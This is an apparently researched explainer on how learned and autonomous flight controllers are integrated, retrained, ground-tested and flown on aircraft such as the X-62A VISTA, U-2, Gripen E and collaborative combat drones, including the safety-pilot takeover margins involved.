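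HAVE HOLIDAYS, the April 2026 test program on the same aircraft, gives a better idea of how long such changes take. The Test Pilot School integrated an agent from a company other than the prime contractor, tested added safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user, and installed more processing hardware for sensors. Kohler, writing for the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, reports that engineers finished all ground testing for this program and for HAVE HEAT, the infrared intercept tests that ran alongside it, within three months. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* adds that the Air Force credited both the modular architecture and the combined government and industry team. One campaign isn't enough to separate their effects, and a skilled team working under a deadline might have been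 quick with a less modular aircraft.

The Air Force's account doesn't include how often the safety rules intervened, whether they altered the agent's commands or removed its control, or whether they ran on the same computer as the agent. If they shared a computer, a fault in it could disable both the rules and the agent, leaving only the safety trips and the safety pilot. Adding an agent, rules and hardware in one program tests them in combination, but makes the cause of a problem harder to find because several parts are new.

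The school also used HAVE HOLIDAYS to reduce risk in designing the "integration frameworks" it will need for outside partners, so it was still developing the procedure for integrating a new partner. The wider Mission Systems Upgrade will add a radar, computing capacity and modern data links. Each new data source gives controllers more information but also adds an interface for engineers to define and check.

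### Containers on the U-2

In 2020 the Air Force tried a faster method of changing software on the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft with one pilot. The method uses containers, which package a program with the files it needs so it runs the same way on different computers. A tool called Kubernetes starts, stops and replaces containers and spreads them across the available machines.

On September 22, Kubernetes ran machine-learning programs across four flight-certified computers on a U-2. The U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Federal Lab achieves flight with Kubernetes* reports no negative effects on the aircraft's flight or mission systems. On October 16, the team changed software in flight. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Performs First Ever Code Change On A Flying U-2* (2020) describes two updates: improved target-recognition software and a small program that wrote time-stamped lines to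 a log. According to the article, this may not have been much of a code change, because starting a new container can resemble a configuration change.

In November, Lockheed Martin flew software containers on the U-2 using the same type of mission computer that the X-62A later received. The company presented the flight as a step toward delivering software in hours instead of months, according to ASDNews' *LM Flies Real-Time, Mission Enabling Kubernetes Onboard U-2* (2020). That goal covered the whole delivery process, and the flight did not measure delivery time.

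On December 15, 2020, a learned program decided how to use a U-2's radar during a simulated missile strike. The pilot flew the aircraft throughout but could not override those decisions. The team gave the program full control of the radar and switched off its access to other subsystems. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020) quotes Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, who compared this arrangement to a breaker box.

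These flights show that a crew can receive new mission software in the air, but they are weak evidence about replacing software that controls the aircraft. The U-2's pilot moves the control surfaces through mechanical linkages, so a crashed container could not directly affect them. Ordinary containers also separate programs less strictly than ARINC 653 partitions do, because they share one operating system kernel, and a fault in it can stop them all. That risk is tolerable for target recognition, but it would be safe for the controller of a fly-by-wire jet only if a separate computer could take over.

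### Centaur on the Gripen E

Saab tested Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, on the Gripen E, a Swedish single-seat fighter. On May 28, 2025, Centaur flew the aircraft in a simulated long-range engagement and told the pilot when to fire. On June 3, it flew the aircraft against a real Gripen D. EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025), which carries Saab's announcement, reports that the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles and sometimes cut off the data from command and control.

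The X-62A keeps its agents on a separate computer, but Saab put Centaur into the Gripen's ordinary avionics. "We are not talking about a separate computer," Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business unit, told Janes. The safety of that choice depends on how the avionics divide the software. According to Saab's *Split Avionics Works*, 10 percent of the code is flight-critical and 90 percent is tactical. Aviation Week describes three layers: computers at the bottom, applications at the top, and a platform between them that hides the computers' details from the applications. Engineers can change an application without changing the platform, and change the computers without rewriting the applications.

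Saab did the second of these when it installed entirely new computers between the first flights of two prototypes, which were 13 months apart. In Valpolini's *Flexibility*, Segertoft says the computer upgrade itself took less than a week.

Segertoft also says that testing a new idea in flight took about 12 months on the older Gripen C/D and takes four weeks on the E. He says the fastest addition of a safety-critical application took "probably seven to eight days". These are a vendor's figures, and he doesn't specify how large the changes were. The four-week cycle applies to Saab's development aircraft, and he expects air forces to update theirs less often. The speed also depended on seven years of work on the avionics before the first flight in 2017.

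*Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot*, from Army Recognition, reports that integration of Centaur began in March 2025 and that the first flight followed eight weeks later. The project had formally started on January 1, 21 weeks before the flight. Either figure is fast for a third party's agent on a frontline fighter. In November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agent on the Gripen E. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* covers those flights but does not report how long the second integration took, which would be a better test of a modular design.

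Saab has published little about what would happen if Centaur commanded something dangerous. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, flew one of the sorties and reported that the agent used the full flight envelope without exceeding limits or causing disconnects, which implies that the aircraft can disconnect an agent automatically. Centaur's commands presumably pass through the flight-critical software, which would apply the same limits to them as to a pilot's. If so, the Gripen avoids the X-62A's reduced flight envelope, but its safety depends more on the partition between the two kinds of software, because both run in the same avionics.

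### Changing suppliers on uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force has used A-GRA most on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In February 2026 the service announced that it had integrated outside companies' autonomy software into both prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this as proof that the service is not tied to one vendor.

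The announcement was based on limited flying. Software from Collins Aerospace carried out a ground operator's commands on the YFQ-42A for more than four hours. Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) quotes an Anduril executive who said the company had worked with Shield AI for several months to integrate its software and looked forward to flying it soon.

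On a later flight, the YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own in mid-flight, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. The Collins and Shield AI software have now each flown on both manufacturers' aircraft. Northrop Grumman switched among several suppliers' programs on its Talon IQ test aircraft, and Janes notes that each program was already queued up on board.

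In the flights, switching between programs that engineers had already integrated took moments, but getting a program onto an aircraft for the first time took months in the one case with a published duration. Open Arsenal advertises that developers can move autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". That might be possible for a second aircraft that follows the same standard closely, but the Air Force hasn't published a timed example.

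The Universal Armament Interface, an older standard, illustrates how much a good interface can save. Liu and Noble put the time needed to integrate a weapon with an aircraft at seven and a half years without the interface and one and a half years with it. They put the savings at about $22 million.

The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A carry no crew, so a poor handover between programs endangers only the aircraft and people on the ground. On a crewed jet, the new controller might take over during a 4 g turn that it did not start. Engineers would need to either allow a switch only in steady flight or show that the new controller can start safely from any state the old one might leave the aircraft in.

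### Where matching interfaces fall short

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's announcement of the two architectures, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, says they allow rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". Liu and Noble, who are Air Force engineers, promise "no airworthiness impacts" only for updates under the AMS GRA, and "reduced" impacts under A-GRA. The difference makes sense because new radar software can't normally move the aircraft, while new autonomy software controls where it goes.

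Two parts can match at the interface but be built on different assumptions. Suppose a new air-data program reports speed in knots, as the interface requires, but sends calibrated airspeed, which reflects the pressure of the oncoming air, instead of true airspeed. At 20,000 feet, 300 knots calibrated is roughly 400 knots true. Every message would still pass the range check. But the height lost in a pull-up grows with the square of true airspeed, so a monitor using the lower figure would calculate only a little more than half the actual loss.

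This kind of mistake destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The rocket used unchanged navigation code from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Engineers had judged the code safe under the Ariane 4's flight conditions, but the Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and a number became too large for the space the software reserved for it. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way.

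Timing problems are harder to see in an interface document. Modern processors contain several cores, which run programs at the same time but share memory and the connections to it. A schedule can reserve a core for the monitor without reserving those shared connections. Neural networks read large numbers of weights from memory, so a network on one core can slow a monitor on another. If the monitor normally takes 3 milliseconds and competing memory traffic makes it take 50% longer, it takes 4.5 milliseconds and misses its 4-millisecond deadline.

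Civil guidance in Europe and the United States now calls for developers to identify this interference and show that critical programs still finish on time. They can limit how much memory traffic each core may generate, or leave the other cores idle while the monitor runs. Without such a limit, their timing measurements apply only to the network they tested, and a larger replacement could invalidate them even if it sends the same messages. Running the monitor on its own computer avoids the problem but requires more equipment.

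Some behavior appears only when parts work together. The Guardrails module and the pilot both did what they should, but the aircraft still bobbed at the altitude floor. Boeing's collision-avoidance network also caused oscillations when it commanded the aircraft's controller directly. Range checks on individual commands would have missed such faults, because they lay in how one part responded to another over several seconds.

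The work of testing every combination grows quickly. Four controllers, three versions of a monitor and two versions of the flight controls make 24 combinations, and a fifth controller adds six more. Engineers can test fewer if they prove that the monitor and backup work for any command the interface allows, which is the aim of the designs discussed earlier. Saab reduces similar work for the Gripen's weapons, whose weight and shape can affect the aircraft's stability. According to Aviation Week, it sorts them into groups with shared performance data, so a new weapon that fits an existing group needs less integration work. A test team could group controllers in a similar way, based on how fast their commands change or how much memory they use, and look more closely at any controller that doesn't fit a group.

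### Who answers for the combination

A controller's supplier can show that its software meets the interface, but it usually can't test the complete aircraft. The aircraft's manufacturer can't see inside the controller, so someone has to take responsibility for the controller and the aircraft together.

Under A-GRA, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center makes the aircraft's manufacturer responsible for integrating the mission autonomy into the vehicle. On the Gripen E, Saab built the avionics and integrated Helsing's agent. On the X-62A, a mixed team of military, government and contractor engineers did the ground testing for HAVE HOLIDAYS, and the Test Pilot School owns the aircraft.

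The A-GRA arrangement gives Anduril an awkward incentive, because the company makes the YFQ-44A and has to integrate and diagnose faults in Shield AI's autonomy software, which competes with its own. If both companies comply with the standard and the combination still malfunctions, each can blame the other or the government-owned interface. The Air Force can reduce such disputes with shared tests. Liu and Noble report work on a common test harness for A-GRA and on stating conditions precisely enough to test them before integration.

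The Air Force goes further for its open weapon architecture and requires a third party to verify compliance, through a dedicated laboratory that Liu and Noble call necessary for safety-critical components. An equivalent laboratory for learned controllers could hold the aircraft model, the monitor and the flight control software, and run each new controller against all of them. It would still need a rule for judging the results. TechConnect's *Open IMA Bridging MOSA for Airworthiness Qualification* describes a similar gap in the US Army's guide to modular aircraft systems, between the modular design and the process for assessing its safety and approving it for flight.

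## Taking a changed controller from training to its next flight

Even if a controller fits the aircraft's interfaces, its developer has to show after every retraining that the new version is ready to fly. Engineers do this by repeating a cycle of simulation, ground testing and flight. Each step is more realistic and more expensive than the one before, so they want to find faults as early as possible.

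The Air Force hasn't published its full procedure for the X-62A, but developers and test staff have described most of the steps below. Some of the stopping rules come from these people, and the rest follow from failures in earlier test programs.

| Step | What should stop the change |
|---|---|
| Retrain the network | Its scores improve, but pilots or engineers see behavior they would not accept |
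| Fly a fixed regression set in simulation | It breaks a safety limit or fails a case that the old version passed |
| Run it on the real flight computer | Its commands arrive late or differ from those in simulation |
| Run it on the parked aircraft | A command has the wrong sign or unit, or the system fails to disengage |
| Record the exact configuration | Any file on the aircraft differs from the one the team tested |
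| Brief the test points | The crew doesn't know what the controller should do or when to stop it |
| Fly from mild to demanding | A safety trip occurs, or the aircraft does something the team did not predict |
| Read the data | The simulator cannot reproduce what happened in flight |
| Decide on the next flight | A difference that affects safety remains unexplained |

### Retraining and the regression set

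Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that in early flights of the X-62A's dogfight tests, pilots found that the company's agent closed on its target too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the agent's training.

Shield AI doesn't give the rule's numbers, but suppose it limits the closing speed, in meters per second, to a tenth of the remaining distance in meters. The agent may then close at up to 100 meters per second at 1,000 meters, but only 30 at 300 meters. At its current closing speed, it is always at least ten seconds from the other aircraft. An agent still closing at 100 meters per second at 300 meters would have three seconds left.

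The rule resembles a control barrier function, but nothing enforces it in flight, and training on it may also change other behavior. A more cautious agent might lose fights the old one won, or drift lower while it waits for a shot.

To expose such side effects, every new version must repeat a regression set, a fixed collection of simulated flights with the same starting positions and opponents each time. Shield AI expected its agent to win more than 90 percent of the fights it began with an advantage and to be destroyed in fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent flew, how efficiently it used load factor, and how accurately it aimed.

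A changed controller can win more simulated fights overall and still have a new fault. If the old version won 920 of 1,000 fights and the new one wins 950, the new one could have lost 40 that the old one won, while winning 70 that the old one lost. Engineers can find those 40 only if both versions flew the same cases. They also need to keep some cases out of development, because repeated tuning against a known set can produce a controller that does well only on that set.

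Winning is a poor measure of safety, so developers need to count violations of the safety limits separately. Shield AI set a floor at 10,000 feet and required its agent to stay at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. The company aimed for "near-zero" violations, so the safety trips and the safety pilot have to handle the few that remain.

### From the flight computer to the parked aircraft

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes the next stage of the build-up, hardware-in-the-loop simulation, from an Air Force test pilot's viewpoint. The controller runs on the real flight computer while a simulator supplies the aircraft's motion. This tests whether the network misses deadlines that it might meet on a faster desktop computer. It also shows whether the new processor changes the network's output, as different graphics processors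 did in the simulated dogfights of 2020.

Cotting told Breaking Defense that he could change the X-62A's software at the aircraft, which then "acts as its own ground simulator". While the aircraft is parked, a controller can therefore send commands through the computers, wiring and cockpit displays that it will use in flight, and the crew can practice disengaging it.

A parked aircraft has no air flowing over its wings, so a mathematical model has to calculate how it would move. If that model leaves out the same effect as the training simulator, the ground test will agree with the simulation and both will be wrong. Ground tests are much better at finding errors in the connections between the controller and the aircraft, such as a roll command that moves the ailerons the wrong way.

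### Recording the configuration and briefing the crew

Because the crew can choose among several agents in flight, the team needs a record of exactly which version flew. Without one, engineers can't use the flight data to justify the next change. A useful record includes the weights, the code, the interface version, the monitor's limits and the aircraft model loaded into the simulation system. For each file, engineers can calculate a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the checksum of the file they tested.

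The crew then needs a list of test points, each with a starting condition, a maneuver and a reason to stop. Cotting described flights in which the team prepared several patterns in advance and the crew selected one at a time. According to DARPA, the 2022 test points varied in their starting conditions, simulated opponents and simulated weapons.

A change to the controller can also make the crew's experience misleading. A pilot who has learned that the old version always levels off at a certain height may wait for the new one to do the same. The briefing therefore has to cover how the new version flew in simulation, including any of the old version's behaviors that it no longer shows.

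A team may also have to limit how many violent maneuvers it puts into one flight, because an airsick observer is less able to notice that the controller is misbehaving. First Lieutenant James Wang, who rode in the front seat during a missile-evasion test, told Aerospace America that the flight was "extremely nauseating".

### Flying, reading the data and deciding

The first test points should leave plenty of time to recover from a mistake. For the closure change, a team might begin with a simulated opponent, then use a real aircraft at long distance, and finally allow a gun approach. If the new version causes a safety trip at an easy point, the crew should not continue to a harder one. They can switch back to the previous version and use the rest of the flight for something else.

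After landing, engineers enter the recorded starting conditions of a fault into the simulator and check whether the controller repeats it. If it does, they can look for the cause, retrain the controller, and see whether the fault disappears. If it doesn't, the simulator lacks whatever caused the fault, and a fix that works in simulation may not work in flight. They then have to improve the simulator first or restrict the next flight to conditions where the simulator matches the aircraft.

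Shield AI reports that its closure change improved precision and safety in the next tests, but gives no measurements. The company had pilots judge whether the agent's decisions were predictable as well as effective, which is probably how they found a fault that didn't show up in the win rate.

### December 2022: changing between prepared controllers

Two programs shared the X-62A's first flights under AI control. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) flew agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in close-range fights against simulated opponents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's program tested basic flying, navigation and simulated fights at longer range.

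The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between December 1 and 16, while Breaking Defense reported about 14. The first flights had been due on December 1, and the teams were still running ground tests the day before. If all 12 flights took place from December 9 onward, the aircraft averaged 1.5 flights a day, close to the two a day that Cotting considered possible.

Engineers switched from one program's software to the other's in minutes, and in several cases the two programs flew within hours of each other. The laboratory claimed it could also do something harder, which was to update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. It gave no timed example and did not say how large such an update could be.

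The aircraft also saved time by letting DARPA skip a planned stage of testing, in which the agents would have flown on smaller aircraft first. Lt. Col. Hefron, the program manager, said that skipping this stage saved a year or more. The decision was reasonable because a small drone flies so differently from a fighter that the agents would have needed retraining anyway, but it meant that the agents' first flights had people aboard.

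### The 2023 dogfights and "flight-critical" changes

The ACE teams went from installing their agents to fighting a human pilot in less than a year. They began with defensive maneuvers, in which the X-62A tried to escape an attacker, and moved on to offensive ones that started nose to nose. The human in the other aircraft largely controls how close the two get during defensive maneuvers, but the agent does more of the closing during offensive ones, which makes an error like the one Shield AI's pilots noticed more dangerous.

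The 100,000 lines that Kohler reports across 21 test flights average nearly 4,800 a flight. A team probably could not have given them all the scrutiny that DO-178C requires at Level A.

Kohler describes the software changes as "flight-critical", but in 2001 Thurling and Landers classed the computers of the VISTA Simulation System (VSS) as not critical to safety of flight. Both descriptions can be right. While an agent is engaged, its software determines where the aircraft goes, so it is critical to the flight in the ordinary sense. By Thurling and Landers' standard, software can fly an aircraft without being critical to its safety, as long as the original controls can take over.

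The separation of the current VSS from the F-16's own flight controls supports this reading, but the Air Force hasn't published how it classifies the computers it installed in 2022 or which programs contained the changed lines. If the changed lines were all in the agents and the software around them, the evidence for the original flight controls was unaffected. If some were in the software that triggers a disengagement, "flight-critical" would have its strict meaning and the pace would be much harder to defend. The first case seems more likely, because the Test Pilot School based its low-risk rating on leaving the safety trips unchanged.

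### HAVE REMY: retraining overnight

In late 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, tested an agent that evades missiles. The aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, and the agent maneuvered to escape without any action by the pilot (Defense One, *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*, 2026).

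The students defined the scenario, helped shape the training and tried the agent in an F-16 simulator before flying it. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and billions of simulated missions. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* adds that the company moved its training from ordinary processors to graphics processors so it could run billions of engagements overnight. Running two billion in 12 hours, for example, would mean about 46,000 a second.

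Overnight training makes it possible to retrain a network between one day's flights and the next. Training a network to fly in the simulated dogfights of 2020 took up to a month, though the comparison isn't exact because evading a missile is a shorter and narrower task than a dogfight.

The Aviationist could not tell from Lockheed Martin's announcement whether the team had flown and retrained the agent repeatedly or only once. Autonomy Global, drawing on a briefing by the head of Skunk Works, reported a repeated cycle in which the team updated the software almost overnight after each batch of flights and flew again the next day. Lockheed Martin says its engineers developed, debugged and tested updates "in hours". These two accounts together are good evidence for a one-day cycle, though neither includes the number of updates or whether any failed its tests.

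The engineers could work this quickly because they could recreate in simulation how the agent had behaved in flight. The students also evaluated monitoring algorithms that measure how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance. Such a measure could make the stopping rule more objective. For example, a team could stop whenever the aircraft's altitude differed from the prediction by more than 100 meters, rather than relying on someone to notice that the flight looked odd.

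According to Autonomy Global, the agent pulled just under 6 g, "right at the aircraft's limit", and kept above a minimum speed. The X-62A's published limit in 2001 was 6.8 g with the VSS engaged, so either the limit has since changed or the team set a lower one for these tests. The agent did well to use almost all of the permitted load factor without exceeding it. The flights don't show that the maneuver would defeat a real missile, because both the missile and the warning were simulated, and the result depends on how accurately the simulation represented the missile.

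### HAVE HEAT: replacing simulated data with a sensor

Until 2026, the X-62A's agents had unusually clean data on their opponents. Search explains that an agent received the other aircraft's state directly from that aircraft, as fewer than 100 numbers, instead of working it out from sensors. Real sensors can produce megabits of data a second, and each kind fails in its own way. A radar warning receiver may report a threat that isn't there, and an infrared sensor may lose a target that has too little contrast with the sky.

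HAVE HEAT removed part of this advantage in April 2026. An infrared pod under the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and passed the track to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin (2026) says that integrating the agents with the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months.

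Adding a sensor takes more work than loading new weights because the agent must also handle lost tracks. Suppose the tracking software assumes that the target keeps flying straight, but the target is turning with a sideways acceleration of 3 g. After two seconds without a reading, the estimated position is wrong by about 60 meters. After five seconds, the error is about 360 meters. When the sensor finds the target again, the target appears to jump sideways. An agent that trained on perfect positions has never seen such a jump and might respond with a violent turn.

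Neither account gives the number of attempted intercepts, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 27. They also omit how often the pod lost the T-38 and whether the T-38 tried to escape. The tests show that an agent can fly a fighter using live sensor data. Search expects more variety in the move to standard F-16s, because their sensors differ between models and often between production blocks of the same model.

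### What three kinds of change reopen

A team can save time by working out in advance which evidence a change leaves intact. Three examples show how much this varies.

| Change | What can stay valid | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in a network of the same size | Interface, timing, monitor, backup controller and safety trips | Regression set, comparison on the flight computer, gradual build-up in flight |
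| A new sensor input | Monitor and trips, if they don't use the sensor | Interface, timing, sensor simulation, training and tests of sensor failures, then all the work for new weights |
| A wider flight envelope | Interface and timing | Limits, backup maneuver, aircraft model and structural margins, then the regression set and build-up |

New weights are the cheapest change, as long as the monitor doesn't rely on predicting what the network will do.

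Developers can test ideas for using a new sensor quickly, even though integrating it is slow. Search describes a simple F-16 training program called Tunnel, in which an agent must fly down a narrow passage without touching the walls. Several training methods and sets of inputs were compared within a week. The final version gave the agent nine distance readings from each of the last four time steps and nothing about the aircraft's own speed or attitude. Developers can use experiments like this to reject a poor choice of inputs before anyone changes an aircraft, but they still need the later ground tests.

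Search reports that once a team joined the ACE flights, the build-up fixed what its agent could observe, what it could command and how it trained. The build-up also required months of planning among dozens of organizations. A team from the Air Force and MIT still trained and flew a new type of network within six months, which Search considers fast for a program in which training could take years. The X-62A's cycle of a day or less starts only after this work is complete.

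Widening the envelope can take the most work of the three changes, even if the network stays the same. In the earlier 45-degree dive example, raising the speed from 200 to 250 meters per second increased the height lost in the recovery from 430 to 627 meters. A monitor set for the lower speed would start the recovery almost 200 meters too low. The network would also be flying in conditions that its training may not have covered, so the team would have to treat it as a new controller in those conditions.

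### Controllers that learn in flight

All these steps assume that the controller stays the same from takeoff to landing. An adaptive controller changes during the flight, so before takeoff nobody can test the version that will land the aircraft.

Engineers from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center flew such a controller on a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engine business jet. It started each trial without any model of the aircraft (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024, *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*). It worked in the inner loop, moving the control surfaces to follow a commanded pitch or roll rate.

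The controller first learns how the aircraft responds. It makes small movements of the control surfaces and fits the measurements to

Δ*x*(next) = *F*·Δ*x* + *G*·Δ*δ*

where Δ*x* is the latest change in the aircraft's motion and Δ*δ* is the change in control surface position. *F* describes how the motion carries on by itself, and *G* describes the effect of moving the surface. At each step the controller pays a cost of

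*Q*·(actual rate − commanded rate)² + *R*·*δ*²

where *Q* and *R* set how much it should care about accuracy and about large control movements. It then chooses the movement that should give the lowest total cost over time, with less weight on costs further in the future.

If *G* has the wrong sign, the controller makes errors worse. On this aircraft, a positive elevator movement lowers the nose, so *G* for pitch should be negative. Suppose each degree of elevator changes the pitch rate by −0.5 degrees per second, and the aircraft is pitching up 1 degree per second too slowly. Moving the elevator by −2 degrees corrects the error. If the controller has learned +0.5 instead, it moves the elevator by +2 degrees and doubles the error.

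In two of the first four trials, the controller learned the wrong sign and commanded the aircraft in the wrong direction. The team had checked the signs of the controller's commands on the ground, but that check could not catch an error the controller learned later in flight. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) add in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* that they had planned a real-time simulation with the flight hardware but lacked an aircraft model in the right form. Such a simulation might have revealed the problem, but only with realistic sensor noise and delays, and the team also lacked accurate sensor models.

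The team published the outcome of all 36 trials, including the failures:

| Campaign | Trials | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Wrong signs in pitch (2), and a test movement that upset level flight in roll (2) |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Too little time to learn |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Flaps moved to 40 degrees and back while the controller was learning |

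In the first ten trials, the controller learned for a set time and then stopped, and five of those trials failed. In the other 26, it kept learning, and two failed. Konatala and colleagues think continuous learning helped because the controller could correct a poor early estimate. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since the team was also improving its test signals and gaining experience.

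The December trials tested adaptation most directly. The controller kept following its roll commands while the crew lowered and raised the landing gear. It also did so in three trials while they extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them. Both trials that went on to 40 degrees failed. The controller had handled 40 degrees of flap when the crew set the flaps before engagement, although the aircraft oscillated slightly. It therefore seems to have difficulty adapting to a large change while the change is happening, which a controller would also have to do after damage.

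Computing time limited how fast the controller could learn. The flight computer ran 1,000 steps a second, which left one millisecond for each. The heaviest learning calculations did not fit in that time, so the team ran them only 20 times a second.

Konatala and colleagues first flew only the part of the controller that learns the aircraft's response, checked the results after landing, and then added the other parts one at a time. During flight, a watchdog compared the motion the controller predicted with the motion the sensors measured, so that the crew could intervene if the two diverged. After each trial, the team erased everything the controller had learned, so that the next trial started from a known configuration without errors carried over from the last one.

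Before the flights, the engineers had also used a program to find which combination of aircraft balance, inertia and response to controls produced the largest errors in simulation. The program varied some of these properties by up to 10 percent. The engineers then tuned the controller for the worst combination. They did not test its resistance to turbulence or its response to an engine failure. They also did not test how it would feel to a pilot, because the computer generated all the commands. The results are encouraging for gentle maneuvers on a stable business jet, but they provide little evidence about a fighter near its limits.

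Lockheed Martin has tested an adaptive flight control system called SAFE on the X-62A. *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* says that SAFE corrects the behavior of existing control laws during flight, so the aircraft doesn't have to land for engineers to adjust them. The company says this can save time and money and that it can add SAFE to any aircraft's control laws, but it has published no measurements. It says the next version will correct errors through online learning.

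Adjusting the controls in the air would shorten the change cycle by removing the stop on the ground, but engineers use that stop to run the regression set and check the configuration. If SAFE learns during a flight, the aircraft will fly each new version before anyone has tested it, with only the safety trips and the safety pilot to catch a bad one.

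## Flying with a safety pilot and near other crewed aircraft

A safety pilot can recognize dangers that nobody wrote down as a limit. For example, the agent may chase the wrong aircraft, or make an ordinary turn toward a cloud or traffic missing from its data. Many of these mistakes take several seconds to become dangerous, which gives an attentive pilot time to stop them. But a violent control movement, or a wrong turn just before two jets pass, may leave the pilot only a second or two.

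### Who does what in the cockpit

On the X-62A, the safety pilot sits in the back. This pilot must be a highly skilled F-16 instructor with special training on the aircraft, and only three people qualified in late 2022, according to Breaking Defense. The person in the front seat needs only a flight physical. A test engineer usually sits there and runs the simulation system and the agents, so the safety pilot can concentrate on where the aircraft is going.

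The front seat can also hold a guest, as it did on May 2, 2024, when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode there. In *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, Hatch and Kozaitis report that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the test. They describe the opponent as a simulated threat, but Shield AI describes it as a piloted F-16. Because the accounts differ, the flight is poor evidence about keeping two aircraft apart.

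Pilots of the VENOM F-16s may have less help aboard. The U.S. Air Force describes a test pilot flying one alone in 2026, and says VENOM pilots monitor the agent and make sure the flight meets its test objectives. Svan reports in Stars and Stripes that the pilot handled the takeoff and the agent flew most of the rest. A solo pilot who looks down to check a test objective stops watching the flight path. Engineers on the ground can do some of that work, but they can't feel the aircraft move or look out of the canopy.

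A test point on the X-62A goes roughly like this:

1. The safety pilot flies to the starting altitude and speed.
2. The person in front loads the simulated aircraft, and the safety pilot engages it.
3. The person in front loads an agent and selects a prepared test point. Pressing a button gives the agent control.
4. The safety pilot compares the aircraft's behavior with the briefing, watches for traffic and keeps a hand near the disengage control.
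5. When the test point ends or something looks wrong, the safety pilot disengages the agent, confirms that the original flight controls are active, and flies.
6. The crew tells the control room and any other aircraft who is flying.

Cotting told Breaking Defense about the first three steps. The other three are ordinary good practice and don't come from a published checklist. Confirming which system is active matters because a display could still show the agent in control after a safety trip, a fault identified in the Have Leash hazard analysis.

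The pilot also has to hold back briefly after an automatic trip. Gray told The Air Current that "you have to almost take a breath for a second" while the aircraft settles. Pulling on the stick immediately could disturb a recovery that is already working.

### How much time a takeover needs

In the 2023 dogfights, the two aircraft came "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour", according to Kohler, who doesn't specify whether 1,200 is the speed of one aircraft or their combined closing speed. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* quotes the Test Pilot School's deputy commandant, Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, giving the same figures for nose-to-nose engagements. The 1,200 is most likely a combined speed, with each jet flying at about 600 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building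 for CCA Applications* reports that the aircraft flew at Mach 2, which is more than 1,300 miles per hour at any normal altitude. That is far too fast for a turning fight and is probably a misunderstanding of the combined speed.

At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second), two aircraft flying straight at each other from 2,000 feet apart would collide in 1.1 seconds.

Neither the Air Force nor DARPA appears to have published a measured takeover time for the X-62A. The Federal Aviation Administration's traditional figures for avoiding another aircraft by eye are about 10 seconds for the pilot to see the danger and decide what to do, 0.4 seconds for the pilot's hands to move, and 2 seconds for the aircraft to respond. A safety pilot already watching the opponent would need much less than 10 seconds, and an F-16 responds faster than most aircraft. But even if the pilot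 reacted in half a second and the jet instantly began a level 4 g turn, it would move only about 25 feet sideways before impact, which is less than its wingspan.

The crews were not in that position, because if 2,000 feet was the closest they came, the jets were passing each other at that moment and no longer getting closer. The gap between their flight paths kept them apart, and the crews must have established it several seconds earlier.

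### Keeping two aircraft apart

An offset between flight paths gives the crew time to react even if the agent turns the wrong way. For example, two jets might be flying at 600 miles per hour on parallel, opposite courses when the agent flying one of them suddenly makes a level 4 g turn toward the other.

| Planned distance between flight paths | Time the agent needs to cross it |
|---|---|
| 500 feet | 2.9 seconds |
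| 1,000 feet | 4.1 seconds |
| 2,000 feet | 5.8 seconds |

If the paths are 2,000 feet apart, a jet that makes a wrong turn five seconds before the two pass can't reach the other in time to hit it. If the turn begins earlier, the safety pilot has longer to respond. If the paths are 500 feet apart, a safety pilot who needs three seconds to take over is too late in the worst case.

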